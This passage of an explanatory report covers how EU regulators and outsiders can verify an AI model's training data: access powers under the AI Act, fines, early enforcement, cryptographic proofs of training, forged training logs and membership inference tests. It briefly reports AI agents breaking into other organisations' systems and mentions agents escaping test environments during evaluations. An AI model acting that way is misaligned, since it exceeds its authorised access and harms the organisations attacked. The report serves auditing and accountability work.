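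Article 74 expressly names training data sets, but Articles 91 and 92 do not mention them. A provider could argue that the legislators left them out on purpose. The Commission could answer that a searchable copy of the data, or a sample, is "additional information". The Commission's reading seems better when only the data could settle a question, such as whether a provider that denied using private chats told the truth. The point is still open because the powers are only four months old.

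| Who | What they can see about training data |
|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | File and data sets for high-risk systems |
| AI Office, for systems it supervises | File and data sets, with powers to inspect premises and order retention |
| AI Office, for general-purpose models | File, further necessary information and, if needed, the model; access to data sets is arguable |
| Notified body | File and data sets for products it assesses |
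| Equality body or similar authority | Documents held by or obtained through the market surveillance authority |
| Company building on a general-purpose model | Type, provenance and curation methods |
| Business using a high-risk system | Relevant information on data sets in the instructions, when appropriate |
| Rightsholder, job applicant or private auditor | Public summary of a general-purpose model |

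The equality body's access could be important in the hiring case. Under the amended Article 77, the market surveillance authority must get documents from the company if the equality body needs them for its work. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask for technical tests of the system. The right of access covers information and documentation, but Article 77 does not expressly mention raw data sets.

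### Confidentiality and fines

Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Authorities may ask only for data that they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Documents on general-purpose models have the same protection, according to *Article 53 obligations for providers of general purpose AI models*. The photographer cannot demand the provider's file from the AI Office on the ground that it might help her lawsuit. For AI systems, the 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office to use what it collects with its new powers only for the purposes of the Act.

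A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring a request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refusing access to the model. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is the same as for these providers' other breaches.

For high-risk systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. In each case, the higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. If the hiring company has a turnover of €40 million, it risks up to €1.2 million for training on inadequate data but only €400,000 for misleading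 the authority about it. The lower fine for misleading gives the company a poor incentive to be honest, although an authority that discovered the truth could presumably fine it for both.

### What the AI Office will not check

The European Commission has stated that the AI Office will not use these powers to determine whether a provider trained on a rightsholder's work, which is the question rightsholders care about most. Under paragraph 26 of the Commission's explanatory notice on the public summary, the AI Office checks whether the provider has met the duty to publish a summary, but does not assess the training data work by work or verify whether the provider used specific content. Recital 108 of the Act takes the same approach to the copyright policy.

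The AI Office can object if a provider lists types of website where the template requires domain names. It can also ask why a field is empty or why two answers conflict. But if a novelist complains that her book is in the training data, the AI Office won't look for the book. It leaves that dispute to copyright law and the courts.

There are sound reasons for this limit. An office that checked individual works would receive millions of requests, and finding a work in the data would not show that the provider infringed copyright, since an exception or licence might apply. But the public authority best placed to inspect the records has ruled out doing so for the people with the most specific questions. A rightsholder who cannot get an answer from the provider must obtain evidence in court or test the model from outside.

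Paragraph 26 describes how the AI Office supervises the summary. It leaves Article 91 in force, and the AI Office may still need to examine data for other reasons, such as checking whether a provider lied in reply to a formal request. It also does not limit market surveillance authorities, which have access to data sets so that they can check the data behind high-risk systems.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

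The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says the Office had been very cooperative and now expects companies to have prepared, including by drafting the documentation and either joining the Code of Practice or complying in another way.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new Article 75a, which concerns AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but must not answer falsely. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models, whose providers "shall supply the information requested". A provider that treated the requests as optional because of their title would be taking a risk.

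The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that they were sent that day to more than 30 providers and covered safety, security and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published training summaries.

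Little is publicly known about what questions on data the requests contain. If that second description is right, the AI Office was partly trying to find out why summaries were missing, which it can do without looking at any training data.

Later reports have been about safety. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after two incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, but did not mention training data.

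Article 55 covers these subjects and adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. Providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. An evaluator might give an agent a hacking task and observe whether it leaves its test environment. The result is evidence of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a given novel was in the training data.

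Data can come into such an assessment indirectly. For instance, a provider may claim that it made a model safer by removing papers on dangerous viruses before training, and an evaluator could ask for evidence that the papers were removed. But Article 55 does not require evaluators to check the public summary or look for particular works, so a clean safety evaluation does not imply approval of the data.

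The AI Office has also opened channels for others to give it information. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists a complaint tool for the public, a separate route for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. An engineer who knows that the provider left a data set out of its file could report the omission, which readers of the file would probably not notice.

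National supervision has developed more slowly. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025, as 高's report also notes. These authorities cannot enforce Article 10 before December 2027.

The AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission is also preparing procedural rules for the AI Office's cases about AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on these rules. Under Article 75d, such rules can cover how an accused company sees the evidence against it and how the AI Office protects business secrets in the process.

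### Why an authority still has to question the records

An authority that has the training data rarely needs a membership test. It can search the data set for the hiring company's 2,000 minority records. A search for exact copies finds all of them, whereas the test in the earlier example missed 200 of 500 members. Searching for altered copies takes more care, but the authority can at least read the records it finds.

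If the provider of a general-purpose model successfully resisted handing over its data sets, the AI Office could still get access to the model through an evaluation under Article 92, and could then run a membership test. The test would be a second-best source of evidence, subject to the error rates of such tests.

Even a perfect search shows only what is in the data set the company supplied. The company might have removed the 2,000 records in a final round of filtering after saving that copy, supplied the data for an earlier version of the model, or added the records after the auditor complained. In each case, the datasheet could match the data and the authority could find all 2,000 records, even though the model on sale was never trained on them.

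## Tying the training records to the model

A provider can guard against this problem by creating evidence while it trains the model. It fixes the contents of its dataset before training starts, then links each stage of training to those contents, up to the model it sells. Researchers have developed three main ways to do this: saving intermediate versions of the model so that someone can re-run parts of the training, having trusted hardware sign a statement of what it computed, and proving the computation mathematically.

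### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. If the hiring company publishes the hash of its training data in March, it can't pass off other data as the original in June, because the hashes won't match. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment, which binds the company to the data without revealing them.

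A Merkle tree lets the company prove that one record is in the training set without showing the auditor all the others, as it would have to with a single hash of the whole file. The company hashes each of its 80,000 records, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. It then publishes the root. To prove that an applicant's record is in the set, the company gives the auditor the record and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, 17 hashes in total. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the 17 hashes in turn, and checks that the outcome equals the root. The number of hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a set of 10 billion documents needs only 34.

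The company can also prove that a record is absent. It sorts the hashes before building the tree, then shows the two adjacent hashes that the missing record's hash would fall between. The auditor has to confirm that the company sorted the whole list correctly, either by checking all the hashes or by relying on a further proof.

The absence of a novelist's file from the set is weak evidence that her novel wasn't used. If the provider's copy contains one extra space, its hash differs from hers, and the provider can truthfully prove that her file is not in the set. Committing to each paragraph separately, with spacing and punctuation removed, would catch more copies but not a translation or a paraphrase.

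A commitment can cover more than the data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that a provider publish this value before training:

H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights) )

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins strings, and weights are the model's parameters. The date of publication matters as much as the value, since a provider that first commits during a lawsuit can choose what to commit to. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) therefore suggests entering dataset hashes in an append-only log before training begins. The operator can add entries to such a log but can't change old ones.

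A dated commitment to a dataset proves only that the dataset existed in that form by that date. A provider could commit to one dataset and train on another.

### Re-running part of the training

Training consists of many small updates. In its simplest form, an update takes the current parameters θᵢ and a batch of training items Bᵢ, and computes

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η · g(θᵢ, Bᵢ)

where g is the average gradient, the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Anyone who has θᵢ, the batch and the settings can repeat the calculation and see whether it leads to θᵢ₊₁.

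Jia, Yaghini and colleagues built a protocol on this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the provider logs successive saved states of the model, called checkpoints, along with the items used to get from each checkpoint to the next, signatures of those items, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier later re-runs some stretches of the logged training and measures how far each result lies from the next checkpoint. A small difference is normal, because processors round numbers and may add them in a different order each time.

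The protocol was meant for disputes over who had trained a model, so it only had to stop cheats who wanted to spend less than an honest trainer. A provider hiding its data from a regulator may be willing to spend more. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which requires the method to catch any false dataset that a provider could feasibly construct.

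Their main safeguard is to calculate the random seed from the data:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

where d₁ to dₙ are the training items and r is a number the provider picks so that it can run several experiments. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item would produce a different seed and therefore an unrelated order, so a provider can't quietly exchange one item for another afterwards and keep the rest of its log.

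Choi and colleagues also found a check that takes little compute and doesn't require re-running any training. A model fits the items it has just trained on unusually well, and the effect fades as training goes on. A verifier can take 1% of the items listed for a stretch of training and see whether the model's error on them drops at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch. They tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 updates, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. The check exposed a provider that had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the listed data in a stretch.

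The test did not expose added data, because a verifier can't test undisclosed items. Additions did move the parameters unusually far, which a re-run then confirmed. But the smallest addition in that experiment was 5% of a stretch of training, or roughly 25 million tokens, the length of about 250 novels. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, which may involve only one novel.

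The verifier in this scheme receives the data, the weights and the code, and needs hardware that can reproduce the training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move most of the work to the provider. Software on the provider's machines records a compact fingerprint of the parameters and a hash of the data at every update, repeats a randomly chosen 1% of the updates as training proceeds, and signs the results into a chain. A verifier can check the finished chain on a single processor core, and can check whether a particular sample was used. However, the signing program runs on the computers of the provider, which is the party under suspicion. The practical version of *Training Witnesses* assumes that the provider can't forge, copy or alter this program, which is deliberately hard to read.

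Liu and Sharma detected with near certainty any data substitution large enough to poison a model. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the software repeats each update with 1% probability, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for 500 false updates but only 1% for a single one. A batch in the GPT-2 experiment held about 490,000 tokens, so a 100,000-token novel would have fitted into one update. Repeating more updates raises the chance of detection but takes proportionally more computation.

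### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the computer's owner can neither read nor alter. Before the program starts, the chip hashes it. The program then hashes the training data as it reads them, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights. The chip signs these hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement, called an attestation, records that this program turned this dataset into this model. An auditor checks the signature. Because the program's hash identifies the program without showing what it does, the auditor also compares it with the hash of a version whose code somebody has inspected.

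*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that does most of the computation in AI training. Large datasets don't fit into the sealed memory, so the program fetches records from an ordinary disk, where the provider could change them at any time. The system therefore hashes each record only when it reads it. Because training reads records in random order, the system combines the hashes with a function whose result doesn't depend on their order. It can also attest to statistics about a dataset, such as a group's share of the records.

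The auditor must trust Intel and NVIDIA to have built the seal correctly and to protect the keys. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory or swapping a GPU, from their analysis. This is less reasonable when the provider owns the data centre and has a reason to cheat than when a customer rents a machine from a large cloud company, so an auditor should ask who had physical access to the machines.

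Scale is another limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that also encrypts the links between several GPUs in one system, but Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs for training spread over many machines to future work, and *Atlas* (2025), a similar framework, lists the same gap. For GPUs without a sealed mode, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model in a trusted central processor, which hands the heavy calculations to the GPU and re-checks a random part of them.

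### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince others that a statement is true without showing them the information that makes it true. Here, the statement is that the provider trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, as *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) puts it. The provider commits to the data and the weights, and writes every training operation as equations. It then answers random challenges to prove that it knows values that satisfy all the equations. A provider with false values would fail these challenges with overwhelming probability.

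The verifier can check a proof within seconds, without trusting a chip maker or seeing the data. The check is reliable only if the cryptography is secure and the equations describe the training correctly. The second condition is difficult to meet because these proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas GPUs round. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that existing systems therefore prove a slightly different calculation from the one the hardware performed.

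Producing a proof is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that needed about 15 minutes per training update for VGG-11, an image model that is small by current standards. The largest models for which anyone has proved an update have 13 billion parameters, according to the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The system used for those proofs, VeriLoRA, handles only a low-compute form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

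The name "proof of training" can also mislead, because zkLLMPoT, by design, excludes the training data from the proof. It proves that a committed model reaches a certain score on texts an auditor picks after the commitment. A provider could use it to prove how well its model predicts the novelist's book, a measurement that membership tests use, but not whether the book was in the dataset.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Largest model tried | Added cost |
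|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and statistical tests (Choi and colleagues) | That the unchecked stretches are as honest as the checked ones | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the computing for training, plus any re-runs |
| Signed chain with random repeats (Liu and Sharma) | A protected program on the provider's machines | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Hardware attestation (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Intel, NVIDIA and physical security | 124 million for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | 5.6% for full training, 1.4% for fine-tuning, with data on disk |
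| Zero-knowledge proof (VeriLoRA, in Xia and colleagues) | The cryptography and the equations | 13 billion, one fine-tuning update | About 1,000 times the update itself |

The figures are not directly comparable. Liu and Sharma measured theirs over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a normal training run. The attestation figures include only the overhead of hashing and signing, on a machine already in its sealed mode.

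None of these methods has been demonstrated on a model near the size of a leading general-purpose model, but a CV-sorter can be much smaller. If the hiring company fine-tuned a licensed 13-billion-parameter model on its 80,000 records in 2,500 updates, proving every update at VeriLoRA's rate of 249 seconds each would take about a week on one GPU. Hardware attestation would add a few minutes to a run of several hours. These proofs are therefore most practical for the smaller companies that build high-risk systems, though the software available today is research software without product support.

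Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the obstacle for the largest models is the current design of the proofs. They propose committing to intermediate results during training and afterwards proving only randomly chosen parts of the training. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Nobody has built the system, and they list 13 unsolved problems and allow about three years for a first usable version.

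### Showing that nothing else was used

Suppose the novelist sues, and the provider produces a flawless record of a training run on a committed dataset that doesn't contain her novel. The provider could still have trained on the novel outside that record.

A developer could train a model on undisclosed data before the recorded run begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that trains on privately scraped data first and then on an approved dataset. A seed calculated from the dataset prevents this, because the verifier can regenerate the random starting weights and check whether the run began from them. But many companies legitimately start from somebody else's model. Their training records would begin with the supplier's weights and would not show what data the supplier had used.

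The provider could secretly add items to the batches during the recorded run. Random re-runs will probably miss a small addition, as the calculation above shows. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs protect against this much better because they cover every record that enters the training computation.

After the recorded training run, the provider could train the model further on the novel and sell that version. To rule this out, the verifier has to hash the weights in use and check that the hash matches the end of the training record. If the model runs only on the provider's servers, the verifier needs either access to those servers or a separate proof that each answer came from the committed weights. One such proof took almost 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model in the work that Xia and colleagues survey.

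The provider produces all the records it submits, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that it could make up a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place. They propose that an auditor install a device that independently records the traffic between the machines during training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further, proposing physical monitoring to capture evidence of all the computing on a cluster. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for checking that a data centre is not being used for frontier training, without revealing what it is used for instead. These measures might expose a large secret run, but they would be disproportionate in a copyright case. Fine-tuning on one novel also takes so little computing that a provider could do it on machines that aren't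 monitored.

The hiring company has an easier task than the provider in the novelist's case, because a provider that denies using a work has to account for everything it did. The hiring company only needs to show one genuine run that included the 2,000 minority records, and an unbroken chain from that run to the product. Extra data elsewhere wouldn't make its claim false.

### Could the same model have come from other data?

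An auditor who re-runs the training assumes that if the listed batches reproduce the checkpoints, the provider used those batches. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) challenged this assumption in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* by showing that different datasets can produce the same model. They were studying unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of some training data from a model. They concluded that nobody can confirm this removal from the model alone, and that an auditor can check only whether the company followed a particular procedure.

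Under the update rule, a batch affects the model's parameters only through its average gradient, and different batches can have nearly the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. A dishonest provider might therefore submit a log that replaces the items it used with harmless ones. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers how a provider could answer a positive membership test with a log that omits the item and still passes a re-run.

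How serious a threat forged training logs pose depends on how much difference a verifier tolerates between a log and a re-run. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, describe a reply by Baluta and colleagues, who would tolerate none because a re-run with the original hardware, software and seeds should match exactly, and no known forging method achieves that. Suliman and colleagues consider this standard unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware, so they measured how much honest re-runs differ and compared that with the errors forged logs produce.

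When a forgery replaced a whole batch, its errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences at two of the three levels of numerical precision tested, and about 100 times larger at bfloat16, a coarse format widely used for large models. Any careful verifier would notice errors of that size. But when a forgery replaced one item in a batch of 100 at bfloat16, its error was sometimes no larger than an honest difference. A novelist or photographer with a single work at stake would face this second kind of forgery. The forger would still have to succeed at every point in training where the item appeared, and success varied widely from point to point. The largest model in the study had under 6 million parameters, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

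A tolerance that is too tight can also hurt an honest provider. In one test, re-running a log on the GPU that had made it gave differences of about 10⁻⁸, while a different model of GPU gave about 10⁻⁷. A verifier using the second GPU with a tolerance based on the first figure would reject a truthful log. A provider can make its training exactly repeatable, which slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6 to 8.2%, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. But Suliman and colleagues found that this removed the differences only when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. On the other GPU, the differences grew to about 10⁻⁶. A verifier therefore needs either the same kind of GPU as the provider or a tolerance based on honest re-runs across both kinds.

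Thudi and colleagues are right that a finished model doesn't identify its dataset. Their objection is strongest when a training log first appears after a dispute has begun, and much weaker when the provider published a commitment to its dataset before training and derived its random seed from that data, because the provider can then no longer choose convenient substitutes.

### What to record now

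The Act requires none of these proofs. Its annexes require descriptions of the data, which a provider can write without hashing any files. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests zero-knowledge proofs of training for regulatory settings such as the Act, but notes that they don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Requiring them from every provider would be hard to justify at present.

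Much of the benefit comes from steps that need only ordinary tools:

- After the last round of filtering and just before training, hash every item, build a Merkle tree and have an outside party date the root.
- Hash the starting weights. If they came from a supplier, note the exact version.
- Calculate the seed from the dataset, and keep it with the code, the settings, the software versions and the type of hardware.
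- Save checkpoints close enough together that a verifier could afford to re-run the stretch between two of them. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes, so the largest providers will have to be selective.
- Hash the final weights, and start a new record for every later round of training, however small.

If Article 4a obliges the hiring company to delete the minority applicants' sensitive data, nobody can re-run the training batches that contained it. An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof made during training would survive the deletion, because it contains only hashes and signatures. To prove that a particular applicant's record was in the set, the company would also have to keep the hashes of individual records, which data protection law may still treat as personal data. It would then need the applicant to supply the record in exactly the form the company processed.

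If the records still exist, a market surveillance authority can rebuild the tree from the dataset it receives and compare its root with the dated root. Records that the company added after the auditor complained would produce a different root. If the roots match, the authority can hash the model on sale, compare the hash with the end of the log, and choose for itself which parts of the training to re-run.

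## Running a membership test and reading the result

A novelist, a photographer or a private auditor usually can't compare hashes or re-run training, because the provider doesn't have to show them its records. They can only query the finished model. Statisticians had earlier developed ways to tell whether a person's data were in a medical dataset, and Shokri and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in 2017. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2017 method as training imitations of the tested model on data the tester controls, then training another neural network to recognise how a model responds to items it was trained on.

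Later tests vary in their details but follow the same order. The tester specifies the item and the claim, chooses a score, measures that score on items the provider can't have used, sets a threshold, queries the model and reports the result.

### Fixing the item and the claim

The claim "They trained on my novel" is too vague to test. The novelist has to decide which edition she means, which passages and which version of the model to test, and whether a close paraphrase counts. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tested books by drawing 100 random passages of 512 words from each. Long passages help, because detection in their experiments improved steadily as texts grew from 32 to 256 words. A positive result applies only to the passages tested, so the novelist needs a further argument to conclude from, say, 60 flagged passages that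 the model was trained on the whole book.

Sometimes the owner doesn't have the item in the form the provider used. A company that trains a model on a podcast may pair the recording with its own transcripts or questions, which the podcaster never sees. *AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation and tries it on 1,285 recordings. Given one recording the model had trained on and one it had not, the test picked out the one used in training about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

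### Choosing a score

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The simplest score, the loss, is the average surprise of the model at the tokens that actually follow:

L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the passage, N is its number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests membership. But a standard copyright notice has a low loss in almost any model, whether or not the provider trained on that copy, and a difficult poem may have a high loss even if the provider trained on it. The other common scores are meant to correct for how predictable the text is.

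One correction divides the loss by the size of the passage after ordinary file compression with a program called zlib:

L(x) / zlib(x)

Repetitive text compresses well, so dividing by its compressed size gives a larger ratio, and the copyright notice no longer stands out. The tester should compare passages of similar length, because the loss is an average and the compressed size is a total.

Min-K%, the score that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks only at the tokens the model found hardest:

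Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

E is the number of tokens in that group, and k is usually 20. The idea is that unfamiliar text tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. Suppose a ten-token passage has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 and two with a probability of 0.01. Its loss is 1.48 and its Min-20% score is −4.6. A second passage in which every token has a probability of 0.23 has almost the same loss, but its Min-20% score is −1.5, so this test would rank it as more likely to be a member.

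A tester can also subtract the loss of a reference model that did not train on the passage:

L(x; suspect model) − L(x; reference model)

The difference is near zero if both models predict the passage well, and clearly negative if only the suspect model does. The best reference is the suspect model before the disputed training. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, compared image generators fine-tuned on three collections with the model they started from. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they identified between 96.6% and 99.8% of the fine-tuning images. This is encouraging for an auditor of the hiring company if the company fine-tuned a licensed model and the auditor can get the licensed version too. It doesn't help the novelist if her book was used in the first round of training, because no earlier model exists.

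Without such a reference, the scores are weak. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on the OLMo 2 language models, whose training data are public, and matched members with non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best tests, including the zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest, ranked a member above a non-member 68% of the time on average. Purpose-written maths problems were much easier to detect. For one set of school problems, the zlib ratio was right 99% of the time on the largest model. Results for ordinary web pages and academic papers were close to chance, and novels probably resemble those more than they resemble maths exercises.

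### LiRA and its comparison models

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, asks how this particular item would score in models trained with it and in models trained without it. The tester trains many comparison models, often 256, on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the item. For a classifier such as a CV-sorter, the tester takes the probability p that each model gives to the item's correct label and converts it to

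φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

which spreads out values close to 0 and 1 so that they roughly follow a bell curve. The tester fits one bell curve to the models that included the item and another to those that did not. LiRA's score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the value φ that the suspect model gives:

Λ = (height of the "with" curve at φ) / (height of the "without" curve at φ)

Suppose an applicant's record carries the label "invite". Comparison models trained without the record average φ = 2, or a probability of 88% for that label. Those trained with it average φ = 3, or 95%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the company's model also gives 95%, Λ is about 7.4, which means this result is about seven times as likely if the company trained on the record as if it did not.

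An "offline" version of the test needs less compute. It uses only models trained without the item and estimates how often such models would score at least as high as the suspect model, which is 2.3% of the time in the example. The tester can train these models once and reuse them for any item that was not in their training data.

LiRA is still the usual standard of comparison, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), but it takes a lot of computing power and doesn't work equally well on every model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models of up to 1 billion parameters to test LiRA. With 128 comparison models and normal training, in which a model sees each text once, LiRA ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly, and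 only 55% on the largest model. Training a small model on half as many texts, each seen twice, raised the figure from 62% to 74%. Repetition therefore makes the test more accurate, but few outsiders could afford to train even one comparison model the size of a leading commercial one.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to continue a passage and counting the matching phrases | Text output |
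| Loss, zlib ratio, Min-K% | Token probabilities for the tester's own text |
| Comparison with a reference model | Token probabilities from both models |
| LiRA | Probabilities, similar training data and the means to train many models |
| Tests on a model's internal signals | The weights, or the provider's cooperation |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its token probabilities. A commercial API may return only text, or probabilities only for words the model generates, so a novelist who wants to use Min-K% on a closed model may need a court or the provider to give her more access. Having the weights as well as the probabilities may add little. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites research in which tests that use a model's internals were at best slightly better than those that use only its outputs.

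### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, the tester needs items that are certainly non-members but otherwise resemble the item in dispute. Suppose the novelist's expert collects 1,000 such passages, scores them and sorts them from most to least member-like. If the expert sets the threshold at the tenth score, 10 of the 1,000 non-members reach it, and the measured false-positive rate is 1%.

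Measuring a lower false positive rate takes many more non-member passages. With 1,000 non-members, a measured rate of 0.1% depends on a single flagged passage. An expert who tests 500 non-members and flags none can't claim a false positive rate of zero, because a test with a true rate of 0.6% would also flag none about one time in twenty.

In their 2023 study, Shi and colleagues chose the threshold that correctly classified the most passages from 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised and 50 first published in 2023. They then applied it to 100 books from a known collection of copyrighted works. In nearly 90 of those books, the test classified more than half the passages as GPT-3 training data. Choosing a threshold for overall accuracy doesn't limit the false positive rate to a set level, so this method is better for surveying many books than for accusing a developer of training on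 a particular one.

Most tests also use the same threshold for every item. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) points out that this controls the false-positive rate only on average. A test with an average rate of 1% could wrongly flag one predictable passage 10% of the time and a more unusual one almost never. Some tests, including Attack R, set a separate threshold for each item by scoring that item on models trained without it. Even an average rate is hard to establish for a large commercial model, and *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that outsiders can't establish one soundly.

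The tester should fix the score and threshold before querying the suspect model. If the tester tries 15 independent scores, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and reports whichever gives a positive result, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%. Querying is quick because most of these scores take only one or two passes through the model.

### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

Researchers often summarise a test by its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, or by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Both measures average over easy and hard cases, and the average includes thresholds or kinds of error that no careful tester would accept.

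Carlini and colleagues showed the problem with the loss score on an image classifier. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members. The loss could therefore help rule out some images, but it was poor evidence that any image was in the training data.

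On similar models, LiRA was right 64% of the time, only a few points better than the loss score. But at the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of the members. For someone who has to prove that a provider used a particular item, the difference in members identified at that rate matters more than the small difference in accuracy.

A test with a high AUC can also miss most members when the false-positive rate is kept very low. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for a small fine-tuned language model. The test found 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 14.0% at 0.1%. Anyone who receives a test result should therefore ask for the true-positive rate at a very low, stated false-positive rate.

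### How likely is a flagged document to be a member?

The probability that a flagged document is a member depends on the base rate as well as the false-positive rate, so even a low false-positive rate isn't enough to determine it. The base rate, or prior, is how common members were among such documents before the test.

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, of which 500 (5%) are members. The test has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it correctly flags 100 of the 500 members and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 non-members. Only about half of the 195 flagged documents are members. If half of all the documents had been members, the same test would have flagged 1,000 members and 50 non-members, and about 95% of the flagged documents would have been members.

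In general, if π is the prior, the share of flagged documents that are members is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

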